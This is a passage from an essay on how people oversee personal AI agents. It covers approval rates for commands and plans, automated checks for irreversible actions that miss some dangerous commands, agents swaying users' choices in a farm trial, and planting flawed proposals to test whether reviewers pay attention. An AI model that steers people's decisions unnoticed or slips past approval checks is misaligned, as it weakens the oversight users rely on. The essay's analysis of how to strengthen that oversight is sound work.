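The simplest remedy is for the agent to ask less often and about larger matters. Claude Code's users reject 3 per cent of requests to run individual commands, but 39 per cent of the plans it submits for approval. Some of that gap may reflect users rejecting plans to get a revised version rather than paying closer attention, but it still suggests that people engage with a question when they can see its point.

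An agent may need to ask its user about only a few of its actions. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* cites Anthropic research in which 0.8 per cent of agents' actions were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions a week and asked only about the irreversible ones would ask eight times. But a system would have to identify those eight, and Anthropic's automated check missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. A check for dangerous actions could also miss a personal one, such as sending a warm reply to a marriage proposal.

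People can also write down their own view before they hear the agent's. In the farm trial, the agent stated its position first in 77 per cent of decisions, probably often before the participant had one. People who write down a view may still adopt the agent's, since participants who had already taken a side switched in 60 per cent of the cases where the agent disagreed. The trial didn't randomly assign people to state a view first, so it can't show how much doing so would help. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could ask for the user's view or give the best argument for each option. This takes time, and a person who commits to a view too early may reject good advice.

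Independent advice is better suited to large decisions. When a wife offers the family home as security for her husband's business debts, English banks protect themselves by having a solicitor explain the risks to her without her husband present. Paul's lawyer could do something similar by speaking to him directly and reading the original offers instead of the agent's summary. That might cost several hundred dollars, which is reasonable for a house but not for a sweater.

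A second AI agent would be cheaper but might not be independent. When the agent in the farm trial had no instructions about which side to favour, it chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. Another copy of the same model would therefore usually give the same advice, and Paul might mistake the agreement for confirmation.

Delays give people time to talk to somebody else and notice an option that the agent left out. They do little for someone who doesn't think about the decision while waiting and then clicks the same button. They can also be harmful if a buyer withdraws or a medical condition worsens. A delay is probably most useful if Paul has to do something during it, such as explain to a friend why he wants to sell.

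None of these remedies shows whether a particular person is still paying attention. Pistillo and colleagues propose testing this by planting flawed proposals and counting the rejections. American airport security already tests screeners in a similar way, by projecting fake images of weapons onto their X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories have to analyse samples whose correct results only the tester knows. According to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has yet published a comparable test of the people who review AI agents' work at AI companies.

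A personal agent could occasionally test Paul by proposing to pay a bill twice. If he approved it, no money would move and the app would tell him what he had missed. These tests would help estimate *b* in the earlier formula, the chance that he approves something he doesn't want, which can't be estimated from his ordinary approval rate alone.

But one person makes too few important decisions for a precise test. Even if Paul rejected all five planted proposals in a year, his true rate of missing them could be as high as 45 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. He would have to reject 59 in a row to bring that upper limit below 5 per cent. A company could combine results from thousands of users to learn whether its approval screen works, but not whether Paul reads it. The results would also overstate how carefully people normally read if they suspected a test and read more carefully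 because of it.

For some decisions, planting a flaw would be cruel, such as sending Nadia a fake marriage proposal or a false diagnosis to test whether she is paying attention. Planted flaws also measure only whether people catch mistakes, and neither option in the farm trial was a mistake. To detect an agent's influence on choices between reasonable options, a company could randomly vary which option the agent presents first, with users' consent and only for minor choices. If people's choices followed the order, the company would know that its agent was making many of the decisions.
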